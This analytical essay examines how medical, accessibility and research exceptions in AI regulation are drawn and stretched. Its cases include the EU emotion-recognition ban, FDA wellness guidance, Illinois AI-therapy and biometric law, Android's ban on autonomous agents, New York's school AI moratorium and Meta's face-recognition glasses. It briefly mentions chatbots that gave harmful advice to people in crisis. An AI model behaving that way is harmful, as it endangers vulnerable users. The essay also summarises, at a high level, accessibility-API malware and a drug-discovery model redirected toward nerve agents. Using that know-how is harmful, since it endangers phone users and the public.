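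The second condition has more gaps. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a camera that monitors a lorry driver for drowsiness needs no exception. Software may detect that a newsreader is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't contain that limit, but the Commission took it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, for consistency. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from how hard an employee types, but not software that infers it from what the employee wrote.

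A seller can use these gaps without claiming any medical purpose. Stress and tiredness often look alike, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that emotions are hard to distinguish from physical states. It also says it is unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool that mainly transcribes meetings.

### How the Commission reads the exception

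The exception in the Act is a single clause about what someone intends the system for. Read on its own, it could cover any product whose maker sincerely describes it as medical. The guidelines make it much narrower:

- "Therapeutic uses" means uses of medical devices that carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.
- General monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify on health or safety grounds. A system intended to detect burnout or depression in a workplace or school remains banned.
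- Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud isn't enough.
- The employer must have an explicit need, must consider less intrusive methods, and must limit the use in time, in scale and in the people it covers.
- Nobody may use the data for another purpose.

The guidelines allow an employer to measure stress or poor concentration when these would pose a specific danger, for example to someone working with hazardous machines or chemicals. The employer still can't use the readings to judge performance.

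The Commission says that emotion recognition may help employees or students with autism and improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. It treats these as medical reasons, but they fit badly with its other examples. A program that tells an autistic employee how a colleague seems to feel is a communication aid, and it isn't obvious that it would need or get certification as a medical device. It also reads the emotions of the colleague, who has no medical need. The Commission seems to have put an assistive exemption under the medical one because the Act had no other place for it.

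The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company could argue that "medical reasons" is broader than "CE-marked devices", since the Act doesn't mention the mark in this clause. But the court usually reads exceptions strictly, and it would probably give some weight to the Act's preamble, which cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. Calling an unreliable reading medical doesn't make it more reliable, but certification at least requires the maker to produce evidence.

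### One call-centre tool under three labels

Suppose a company sells software that scores how angry or tense call-centre agents sound, and first markets it as performance monitoring. Article 5(1)(f) bans this, and the guidelines give almost the same example. The ban depends on what the software outputs and whose voice it analyses. If it scored only the customers, the ban wouldn't apply, though the Act would class the software as high-risk. An agent could also use it for personal training, as long as the results never reached the people who decide on pay or promotion.

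The company then renames its product a wellbeing assistant, which warns managers when agents show signs of strain. The analysis hasn't changed, and the product is still banned because general stress monitoring falls outside the exception. A call centre has no dangerous machinery that would make the safety rule apply. Surveys showing that agents like the product wouldn't help, since the Commission wants an objective medical or safety need. A version that showed each agent's score only to that agent would have a better case because it resembles the training example, but the guidelines don't say whether it would be lawful.

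Finally, the company seeks certification for the software as a medical device that detects depression from speech. EU law defines a medical device by the purpose its maker states, so the company can still choose its label, but meeting the requirements for this one is expensive. The company must supply a clinical evaluation, and most diagnostic software needs approval from a notified body, an independent certifier that manufacturers choose and pay. This carries some of the risk of paid approvals described earlier, although a certifier reviews a product once for all its users, and national authorities supervise its work.

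Even with the CE mark, the call centre probably couldn't run the tool on all its staff, because the Commission's example of a banned depression detector makes no exception for certified ones. The most defensible use would be for a clinician to assess an employee who had asked for help and keep the results from the employer. The relevant evidence would then be the purpose stated in the certification, the employee's medical need, and the record of who can see the results. An employer who used the device for another purpose would be doing the equivalent of off-label prescribing, without the freedom that US law gives doctors.

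Some invented figures show why it matters how widely the tool is used. Suppose it flags 80% of people with depression and clears 80% of people without it, and 50 of the centre's 1,000 agents are depressed. It would flag 40 of them, along with 190 agents who aren't depressed, so more than four in five of those flagged would be false alarms. Among patients a doctor already suspects of having depression, perhaps half have it, so four in five of those flagged would be depressed.

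### Enforcement so far

Regulators were dealing with products like this before the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse the emotions of callers and staff in recorded customer calls, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

The best-documented case since the ban took effect concerns Myndoor, an Italian start-up. Its plug-in reads the messages that employees write in Slack or Teams and estimates their stress. Each employee chooses whether to switch it on. An employer that paid for the service could ask for a weekly report on overall stress levels if at least ten people were using the plug-in.

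Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, shows how easily the description of such a product can change. In the privacy notice it gave the authority in July 2025, Myndoor said it processed data for "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance". By December the company was saying the service's only purpose was to support users' mental wellbeing.

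The medical description didn't help, because under Italian law only the occupational physician may pursue a medical purpose at work, and employers may not collect information about workers' emotional state in any case. The authority had no objection to employers buying a service whose results they never see, which it compared to paying for health insurance or counselling. It was concerned about the report, which only one company had ever received. It formally warned that sending such reports would probably break the law, but imposed no fine because it hadn't established a violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

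The authority also cited Article 5(1)(f), although Myndoor analyses written text, which the Commission's guidelines place outside the ban. It may have read the ban more broadly than the Commission does, or cited the article only as extra support, since the warning didn't depend on it. Either way, the case suggests that older privacy and labour laws may do much to keep the medical exception narrow. The AI Act also lets member states protect workers more strictly, and the Commission says they could prohibit emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

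Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September 2026 that Denmark had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*).

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could widen what employers may do. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists protection from excessive monitoring among the act's aims, but a leaked draft would reportedly let employers use data from workers' brains to include disabled employees and to track fatigue, concentration or stress. The source for this, Говорит Москва's *В Евросоюзе предложили разрешить работодателям изучать мозг сотрудников*, deserves caution because it is a second-hand Russian report citing the outlet Rapporteur. The Commission is due to present the text on 15 December and may change it first. If the reported wording survived,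 disability inclusion would appear in the same clause as the stress monitoring that the 2025 guidelines rule out.

### Manipulation as treatment

The AI Act also bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Recital 29, part of the preamble, says these bans should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation. These practices must follow the applicable law and medical standards, such as explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

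A rehabilitation program might exaggerate on screen how far a stroke patient has moved a weak arm, to encourage the patient to keep trying. This is deception, and it may stop working if the program discloses the exaggeration every time. The patient can still agree beforehand to a treatment that includes misleading feedback.

Recital 29 probably changes little, because the ban on manipulation already requires significant harm, which good treatment shouldn't cause. A recital also can't override the law's articles. But recital 29 is better drafted than the emotion exception in one respect, because it protects practices that meet medical standards, whereas the emotion exception refers to what someone intends. A companion app that calls itself therapeutic but has no clinician, treatment plan or informed consent would struggle to rely on the recital.

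### Avoiding the medical label in the United States

The call-centre company would have the opposite incentive in the United States. No federal law there bans emotion recognition at work, so the company wouldn't gain an exemption by claiming a medical purpose. The claim would bring the product under the FDA, which regulates devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The company could try to avoid that regulation by calling it a wellbeing product, a label that wouldn't qualify it for the medical exemption in Europe.

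Congress wrote part of this incentive into law in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act excluded software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's guidance on general wellness products also covers hardware. The agency doesn't apply its device requirements to products that make only wellness claims and pose little risk. Stress management is one of its standard examples of a wellness claim.

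In January 2026 the FDA reissued this guidance and made it more permissive. A non-invasive wearable may now report estimates of blood pressure and similar measurements as wellness information. Its maker can't claim that it diagnoses or treats disease, offer it as a substitute for an authorised device, or prompt users to take specific medical action.

Six months earlier, the FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In those six months, the agency's policy moved towards what a company was already selling, although the medical meaning of blood pressure hadn't changed.

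A reasonable argument for the change is that many people with high blood pressure don't know they have it, and a rough estimate may send some of them to a doctor. But a falsely normal reading could keep others from going, and a company whose product stays in the wellness category doesn't have to show the FDA how often that happens.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision-support software in the same month. Under the 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a device if it meets four conditions. It can't analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision, so advice given directly to patients doesn't qualify. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently rather than rely mainly on the software.

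The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as failing the third condition. Under the 2026 version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive for makers to add bad options to escape regulation. It also makes the doctor's review more important, but the exemption requires only that a doctor be able to check the software's reasoning. David Brody's 30-second refills at Done show how little review a professional's signature can involve. Makers normally decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, without applying to the FDA.

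A California bill, AB 1883, would prohibit employers from using AI to infer workers' emotional states, according to Rosanes (2026) in *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*. Santiago (2026) reports in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* that the ban would also cover the collection of neural data.

### Laws on AI therapy

Several states have restricted AI in mental health care. Illinois passed one of the strictest laws in August 2025, and it took effect immediately. It allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, which it defines as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. A company that offers AI therapy to the public risks a fine of up to $10,000 per violation.

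In Illinois, licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks such as preparing notes. The supporting tasks require the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes a session. Therapists may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions, or produce a treatment plan that they haven't reviewed. They also may not use it to detect emotions or mental states, whereas therapy is the main setting in which the EU allows emotion recognition at work or school.

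The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A workbook on anxiety clearly belongs in the last group. A general chatbot that discusses a user's anxiety every night for a year is much harder to classify, because it may never have claimed to be a therapist. If the exemption depends on what a product purports to be, a disclaimer can greatly help a company's product qualify.

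Nevada passed a similar law two months before Illinois. It bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and from offering AI programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Licensed providers may still use AI for administrative tasks. Utah regulates mental health chatbots rather than banning them. The chatbots must disclose that they are not human, and the companies behind them may not sell users' health information. The law does not cover programs that deliver only scripted material, such as guided meditations.

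These laws respond to cases in which chatbots gave harmful advice to people in crisis. But they may most burden companies that openly call their product treatment. Woebot Health, which was seeking FDA authorisation for its therapy chatbot, shut its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. People can still talk about depression with a general chatbot, whose maker has made fewer promises about that use and done less testing for it.

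### Nurses' fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois also has the clearest example of a court reading a health exception broadly. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private organisations to give notice and get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. The act does not cover "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" or information collected, used or stored for "health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law.

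In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, nurses sued over medication cabinets that opened with a finger scan, saying their employers had never obtained the required consent. The hospitals and the cabinets' makers answered that the scans served patient care because the cabinets controlled who took which drugs. The nurses replied that HIPAA protects patients' information, so an exclusion that refers to HIPAA must cover only patients' information. An appellate court had agreed with the nurses.

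The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the hospitals in November 2023. It reasoned that "or" separated two categories, information that comes from a patient and information that is for treatment, payment or operations. HIPAA only defines those last three terms. A nurse's fingerprint could therefore fall into the second category. The court said it was not excluding all biometric data from health care workers, so a scanner that a hospital used only to record working hours might still need consent.

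This reading of the words is plausible, but HIPAA doesn't protect a nurse's fingerprint as patient information, and after *Mosby* the state law doesn't protect it either when the scan serves patient care. Patients would have lost little under the narrower reading, because hospitals could have kept the cabinets and asked nurses to sign a form.

The potential damages may help explain why hospitals fought so hard. Earlier in 2023 the same court had held that every scan without consent was a separate violation, with damages of at least $1,000 each. A nurse who opened a cabinet ten times a shift for 200 shifts could have claimed $2 million, although judges could award less. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one recovery. When penalties are this large, defendants have a strong reason to argue for a wide exception, and judges may be more open to that argument.

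Federal judges have also read the patient half of the exclusion broadly. In 2020, one dismissed a claim over software that scanned shoppers' faces so they could try on glasses online, treating the service as health care. Like the second half of the Illinois exclusion, the EU's emotion exception depends on purpose rather than on who the person is. The Commission insists on a narrow reading to try to prevent the same result, but so far this is only guidance.

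### Medical AI in proposals to halt training

Some people want to stop the training of the most capable AI systems because they think such systems could escape human control. The usual objection is medical, since AI might help find new drugs. Published proposals handle this objection in different ways.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter contained no medical exception, but it did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", so it would not have applied to a medical model no more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's shorter statement of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. Its preamble says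 that AI tools may bring unprecedented health, but the statement also has no medical exception, so it exempts medical AI only if that AI is not superintelligent.

In a 2023 *Time* essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of a halt, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and wrote that "There can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries." He then said that, if he had complete freedom to write the law, he might exempt AI trained "solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology". These systems could not be trained on internet text, and their training would have to stop before "they start talking or planning". He would drop the exception if it complicated matters even slightly.

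Unlike most of the exceptions in this history, Yudkowsky's wording limits the training data and the system's abilities, which an inspector could check, as well as its purpose. A company couldn't train a general chatbot and then call it a medical one. Many medical language models are adapted from general ones. Google's MedGemma, for example, is a version of its Gemma models with further training on medical data. An exemption for "medical AI" without these limits could therefore allow the general training run that the halt was supposed to prevent.

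Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a fuller draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs above 10²². An international body could authorise exceptions for fields it considered safe, and the draft's examples include medical technology and self-driving vehicles. This is looser than Yudkowsky's exception because it names fields and lets the international body set the conditions. But developers don't approve their own applications, and the body can see the hardware they use.

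Without such a carve-out, the treaty would have blocked ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins but can't hold a conversation. ESM3 used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the proposed ceiling. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used a few hundred times less computing than the ceiling.

A biology exception can also let through dangers other than the one the halt is meant to prevent. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring of a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The model was small and had nothing to do with superintelligence, so a treaty body that asked only whether a medical system might escape human control would have approved it.

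## Accessibility exceptions for AI on phones, in schools and in smart glasses

The European Commission placed accessibility tools under the medical exception to the EU's ban on emotion recognition. Elsewhere, accessibility is itself a reason to allow something that a rule otherwise forbids. On Android phones, developers have used an interface built for disabled people for password managers, automation and fraud. New York City's schools have a ban on generative AI with exceptions for disabled pupils and English learners, and the exempt group may grow. Meta reportedly planned to offer face recognition in its smart glasses to blind people first and then to everyone else.

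A count of exempt people would be very informative about schools but much less so about phones or smart glasses, because nobody checks whether people who install an app or buy the glasses have a disability.

### An interface that screen readers need

Android normally stops apps from reading or controlling each other, so a weather app can't read the balance in a banking app or press "Send" in an email. The AccessibilityService API, an interface for assistive apps, lifts much of this restriction once the user gives permission. An app that uses it can read the text and buttons on the screen, follow what the user taps or types, and press buttons or enter text in other apps.

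A screen reader needs nearly all of this. When a blind person slides a finger across the glass, the software has to find the button under the finger, speak its label, and press it if the person double-taps. It has to work in banking apps too. Someone who can operate only a single switch needs software that highlights each button in turn and presses the chosen one. Google can't remove the dangerous part of the interface and leave the useful part, because reading a bank balance aloud and stealing the money start with the same access.

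Developers soon found other uses for Android's Accessibility Service. Password managers used it to find and fill in login boxes, and automation apps used it to press buttons in apps they couldn't control any other way. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* describes malicious apps that also used it, spying on people by intercepting what they entered or tricking them with fake overlays, which can put a false login screen on top of a real one.

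In 2017 Google tried to restrict Android's accessibility interface to apps that help disabled people. It retreated after protests from developers with legitimate uses, many of whom had no other way to offer the same features. By 2021, according to XDA Developers, there were recommended ways to offer many of those features without the interface. Password managers, for example, could use Android's autofill system.

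Google tried again that year to limit use of the accessibility interface, but this time it mostly allowed apps to use it for other purposes, with conditions. Apps designed to help disabled people could declare themselves accessibility tools. Other apps could still use the interface if their developers filled in a form, got Google's approval, told users what data the app collected and obtained their consent.

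### The ban on apps that plan for themselves

An ordinary automation app follows steps that a person wrote in advance, but an AI agent can work out which button to press on an unfamiliar screen. With the accessibility interface, it could run most of a phone. Since 28 January 2026, Google has prohibited apps from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google's *Preview* of the change described it as a clarification of existing rules. Google said it was worried that such apps could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, or act without the user's knowledge or consent.

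The ban does not cover simple automation. An app may use the interface to silence the phone whenever a meeting starts, because it is following a fixed rule that the user chose. An app told to book the cheapest taxi is not allowed to use the interface, because it has to open several other apps, compare prices and decide what to press.

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* allows verified accessibility tools to act autonomously, as long as the autonomous functions serve the tool's core purpose of assisting disabled people. The case for the exemption is strong. Booking a taxi by voice might take a dozen separate commands for someone who can't use their hands, and an agent could reduce them to one.

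An app qualifies only if its primary purpose is to support disabled people. Google gives the example of a voice-activated assistant for a general audience, which doesn't qualify even though it would help people with motor impairments in some situations. Password managers, automation tools, antivirus software and monitoring apps don't qualify either. A developer who claims the status has to describe a core feature that needs the interface, say which disabilities the app serves and who its target users are, and link to a short video of the app in use. Google also expects the app's Play Store description to make the intended users obvious.

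All of these questions concern the app, so once it qualifies, anyone can install it, as with compounded drugs. Suppose Google approves a company's agent for people with severe tremor, and 200,000 people install it, of whom only 20,000 have a tremor. Nine in ten users would fall outside the group that justified the exemption, but the app would probably still pass because its design and stated purpose haven't changed. Google could ask users for medical proof, but then a blind person might need a doctor's letter to install a screen reader.

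It is debatable whether someone without a tremor erodes the ban by knowingly installing a well-made agent, because the ban is meant to stop apps from acting without their users' knowledge. I worry more about a general agent whose developer rewrites the store description to mention motor impairments.

Relabelling an agent as an accessibility tool would give it more power over the phone. It would also give people less warning of that power, because accessibility tools are exempt from the disclosure and consent screens that Google requires of other apps. Developers therefore have two reasons to try it.

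There seem to be no public figures on how Google applies the test. The number of apps that claimed the status before and after January 2026, and the number Google refused, would show whether agents are moving into the category. Google can suspend an app or close a developer's account over a deceptive declaration, but this deters only developers who want to stay in the Play Store. People can also install Android apps from elsewhere, so malware makers can avoid the declaration by distributing their apps outside the store.

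Google also makes its own AI assistant, Gemini, so a rule that stops other companies' agents from operating Android phones may suit its business, although the reasons it gave were all about safety and transparency. The exemption does not help a disabled person who already relies on a general assistant and has to hope that someone builds a specialised one.

### New York's classroom ban

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' direct use of generative AI, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. High schools may use it in career courses and in five approved pilots, which can include up to 50,000 students.

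The New York City Public Schools policy has two accessibility exceptions, one defined much more narrowly than the other. One fully exempts assistive technology that a pupil gets through an IEP or a 504 plan, the two kinds of disability plan that American schools write. The law requires the city to provide whatever technology a child's team writes into a plan, so the city had to make this exception.

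The looser exception lets disabled pupils and English learners keep "other necessary tools". Some of these, such as technology that helps pupils communicate, support them "outside of mandates". The published policy doesn't specify who decides that a tool is necessary when no plan requires it.

Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* reports two examples that officials gave, and few people would object to either. One is eye-tracking technology for students with cerebral palsy. The other is Hello App, which the city's education department created to help pupils learning English communicate with their teachers.

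Other tools will be harder to classify. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, notes that some translation and read-aloud tools now use generative AI. A child with dyslexia may need software that reads a passage aloud. If that software can also summarise the passage and answer the questions at the end, it does much of what the moratorium is meant to prevent. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein to expect "weird, unexpected edge cases".

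### How many pupils could qualify

The city's announcement doesn't include the size of the exempt groups, but other figures allow a rough estimate. In recent school years, a little over a fifth of the city's public-school pupils have had an IEP. Perhaps another 3% have a 504 plan, if New York is near the national rate. Pupils normally have only one of these disability plans, so about 25% would have one or the other. About one in six pupils have been learning English over the same period.

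Some children belong to both groups, so adding the two percentages would count them twice. The table shows how much the overlap matters among 600,000 pupils.

| Share of English learners who also have a disability plan | Pupils in at least one group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 150,000 |
| A quarter | 37% | 222,000 |
| None | 41% | 246,000 |

The middle row is the most realistic, because it assumes that English learners have disability plans about as often as other pupils do. The rates are citywide and may be too high for the youngest children, many of whom haven't had an assessment yet. Even so, probably a third or more of the pupils under the moratorium belong to a group that could qualify for some exception.

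Far fewer pupils will use generative AI because of a disability plan than have one. Many plans call for support such as speech therapy or a smaller class, and most assistive technology isn't generative AI. If one in ten pupils with a disability plan needed a generative tool, that would be 15,000 children, or 2.5% of those under the moratorium. Use of the exemption could therefore grow many times over without any new diagnoses, if schools gave AI tools to more of the pupils already in the exempt groups.

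Families have less reason to push for this than for extra exam time. The moratorium applies only at school, so a child can still use a chatbot at home. Younger pupils also face less competition, although the city's selective high schools consider seventh-grade marks.

Software companies have a stronger motive. The city is disabling AI features in 38 products that its schools use. Chalkbeat reports that one of them is Amira, a digital tutor in 222 schools. A company whose AI feature is disabled for general classroom use could offer it instead as support for disabled pupils or English learners. There is no evidence that any company has done so, and some of these products may help those pupils.

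Any new request for software under $25,000 now goes through an extra review by the city education department's technology, legal and contracts staff. But officials described no clear way to enforce the policy once a product is in a school, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani conceded that much of the work would fall to teachers and principals.

### What would show widening in schools

The most useful figure would be a monthly count of disability plans that require a generative AI tool, broken down by school and product. If the count rose mainly among children who had held plans for years, their teams might be meeting an old need with a better tool, or might have been persuaded by a vendor. A jump in new 504 plans that provide little except AI would look more like families trying to avoid the moratorium.

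Plans wouldn't capture the tools that schools provide outside mandates, so the city would need records from the software showing how many pupils use it and which features they use. Those records could show, for example, whether pupils mostly use a translation app to write their essays rather than to translate.

Comparing neighbourhoods would also help. If the growth were concentrated in wealthy districts, it would resemble the pattern in extra exam time. Growth in schools that had hardly any assistive technology before would suggest that their pupils had been going without help they needed. Neither pattern would prove much unless someone also checked whether the children could now follow lessons they couldn't before.

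All of this needs a baseline, which the city may not have. According to Chalkbeat, officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools use and declined to release the results of a survey on the subject. They could still reconstruct part of the baseline by searching disability plans from before September 2026.

The Technology in Schools Coalition, which includes students, parents, teachers, union officials and technology experts, is due to deliver policy recommendations in April 2027, when the moratorium will have been in force for about seven months. The coalition's task includes assessing the moratorium's effects, so it would be well placed to ask for these counts, but the city hasn't promised to collect them.

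Los Angeles announced a broader moratorium at about the same time, covering students in every grade. The same federal disability laws apply there, so the district must also provide any technology that a student's plan requires. Pressure on that exemption could be greater than in New York because the Los Angeles ban, unlike New York's, includes older students, whose grades count towards college admission. Klein reports that the district told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results. That instruction is hard to follow because the summaries appear whether or not students want them, so the limit is blurred even before anyone applies for an exception.

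### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

The smart glasses Meta makes with EssilorLuxottica have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that can describe what the wearer is facing. No federal law limits face recognition in glasses to blind people, so Meta wouldn't need an assistive exemption to sell that feature, though it would need the public to tolerate it.

It might also need consent. Under a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, the company agreed to obtain "affirmative express consent" from users before scanning their faces, according to Gizmodo (2026). Two years later it shut down the tool that recognised faces in Facebook photos and deleted more than a billion face templates. Because the agreement refers to users, it may do little to protect passers-by who have never had a Facebook account.

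Early in 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal Meta document from May 2025. According to the summary in MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, Meta had planned to release a face-recognition feature called NameTag to attendees of a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. The conference release never happened. The document also described the political moment as good for a launch, because groups likely to attack the company "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

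The company may have had innocent reasons for starting with blind people, who stand to gain the most and would quickly find out where the feature fails. But the remark about distracted critics shows that the company was also thinking about how to limit opposition, and starting with a group that few people would want to criticise could help do that.

The Times also reported that Meta was considering whom the glasses should identify. The options included people the wearer already knows through a Meta service and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Meta replied that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach if it released anything.

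Senators Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley then wrote to Meta. They asked, among other things, whether people whose images the glasses capture could have their biometric data deleted, and they wanted answers by 6 April, according to *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, from Senator Merkley's office.

In June WIRED found code for NameTag inside the Meta AI app, which people use with the glasses. Horne (2026) notes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the core components had been there since January. The feature didn't appear to be switched on, and Campbell (2026) described it as unreleased in *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*.

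*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code could convert faces captured by the glasses into biometric signatures and store on the phone any faces it didn't recognise. Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report and denied that the two were related.

Meta spokesman Ryan Daniels said that "nothing has shipped to consumers", that the company had made no final decision, and that it wasn't building a central face database (TechCentral.ie, *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*). The first claim is fair if it refers to a working feature, but it is misleading about the code, which was already in an app on some 50 million phones.

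### The accessibility argument

Meta had been promoting the glasses to disabled people for uses that did not need face recognition. In May, Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) profiled Donald Overton, an army veteran who lost his sight in Iraq and uses the glasses to read menus and find his way through airports, and Noah Currier, a Marine Corps veteran with quadriplegia who uses them to take photos and videos entirely by voice.

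In July, a month after the code became public, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued for face recognition in an interview described in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026). He said the blind community's top request was to know who was in the room. They only wanted to identify people they knew, he said, and weren't asking for a global database of faces. He added that a group for veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request because its members often struggle to remember people.

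Bosworth gave no figures, but the need he described is real. Microsoft's Seeing AI, a free app for blind people, has long let users save the faces of friends so the app can announce them. Microsoft also set a precedent for limiting such abilities to assistive products. In 2022 it stopped selling general customers software that inferred emotions from faces, but said it would keep using the technology in apps such as Seeing AI.

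Bosworth described something much narrower than identifying strangers from their Instagram accounts. A feature that matched his argument would recognise only people the wearer had added, preferably with their agreement. His second example is harder to limit, because knowing "who I'm talking to and how do I know them" is a serious need after a brain injury, but salespeople at conferences often want the same help.

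Even the narrow version has to scan strangers, because the software can't tell that a face is unfamiliar until it has compared that face with the saved ones. As an invented example, suppose a wearer has saved 200 people and passes 500 strangers in a day, and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000. The software would make 100,000 comparisons that day, so about once a day the glasses would give a stranger a friend's name. A sighted wearer would usually notice the mistake, but a blind wearer might greet or trust the stranger.

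With 100 million public accounts to search, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 wrong matches for every stranger. Meta would need far more accurate matching, or other clues such as location, to make that version work. It would also collect much more information about people who never agreed to take part.

### What blind people have said

Blind users have mostly judged the glasses as they are now, without face recognition. AccessWorld, the magazine of the American Foundation for the Blind, called them a potentially valuable tool that Meta hadn't designed specifically for blind people. In CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, a user named Lakrout welcomed the chance to have street and subway signs read to her. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, said in the same report that the glasses worked well for some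 things but not others. A legally blind reviewer for Consumer Reports took them travelling and found them a "mixed bag".

Meta presents its smart glasses as a product for everyone that disabled people helped to shape. Meta (2026) describes an event at its Singapore office where more than 100 people, including blind users, accessibility organisations and policymakers, tried them. The American Foundation for the Blind, however, has called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

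On 7 July, the same week as Bosworth's interview, the National Federation of the Blind (2026), the largest membership organisation of blind Americans, passed 16 resolutions at its annual convention. None has face recognition in its title. In one, the federation demands that Meta fix defects that make Facebook hard to use with a screen reader, and urges it to overhaul the website by July 2027. This is a more basic request than face recognition, but it doesn't refute Bosworth, since an organisation's resolutions tend to be complaints and blind people may well ask Meta for face recognition in other settings.

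In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (2026), Ariana Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, accused Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a feature that threatens everyone's privacy. She acknowledged that some blind people find the glasses useful and that some already use other apps with face recognition. But she objected to identifying people through Meta's social networks, which goes well beyond what those apps do.

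She also pointed out that disabled people are among those the glasses put at risk. A blind passer-by can't see the small light that shows when the glasses are recording. Disabled people are also more likely than others to suffer stalking and violence from a partner, which face recognition could make easier. An assistive use for the wearer can therefore harm other disabled people.

When Aboulafia wrote in August 2026, Meta had said it was exploring NameTag but had not committed to launching it or said whether sighted customers would get it too.

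## Research exceptions for AI data and restricted models

Meta controls the software in its glasses, so it can still limit face recognition to blind customers. Researchers rarely have that much control over what they make. A research project can leave behind a dataset, a model or a working cyberattack that other people can use for years, whereas a patient's pills run out. Like the exemption for compounded drugs, a research exception can therefore end up serving people it wasn't written for, even if every applicant was honest and the eligibility test never changed.

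### Two exceptions for copying

EU copyright law generally requires permission to copy a photograph, even if only a computer will process the copy. The 2019 Copyright Directive made two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access, for scientific research. Rights holders can't opt out, and a contract that forbids the copying is unenforceable. A research organisation can be any body whose main aim is research, not just a university, if it is non-profit, reinvests all its profits in research or has a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

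Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the rights holder has opted out. For material published online, rights holders are expected to opt out in a machine-readable form.

### From a non-profit to image generators

In March 2022, LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. To build it, LAION downloaded the images and used a model called CLIP to check whether each caption matched its picture. It then published the links and captions but not the images. German law lets researchers share their copies only with a limited circle of colleagues and reviewers, but the published dataset contained no copies of the images.

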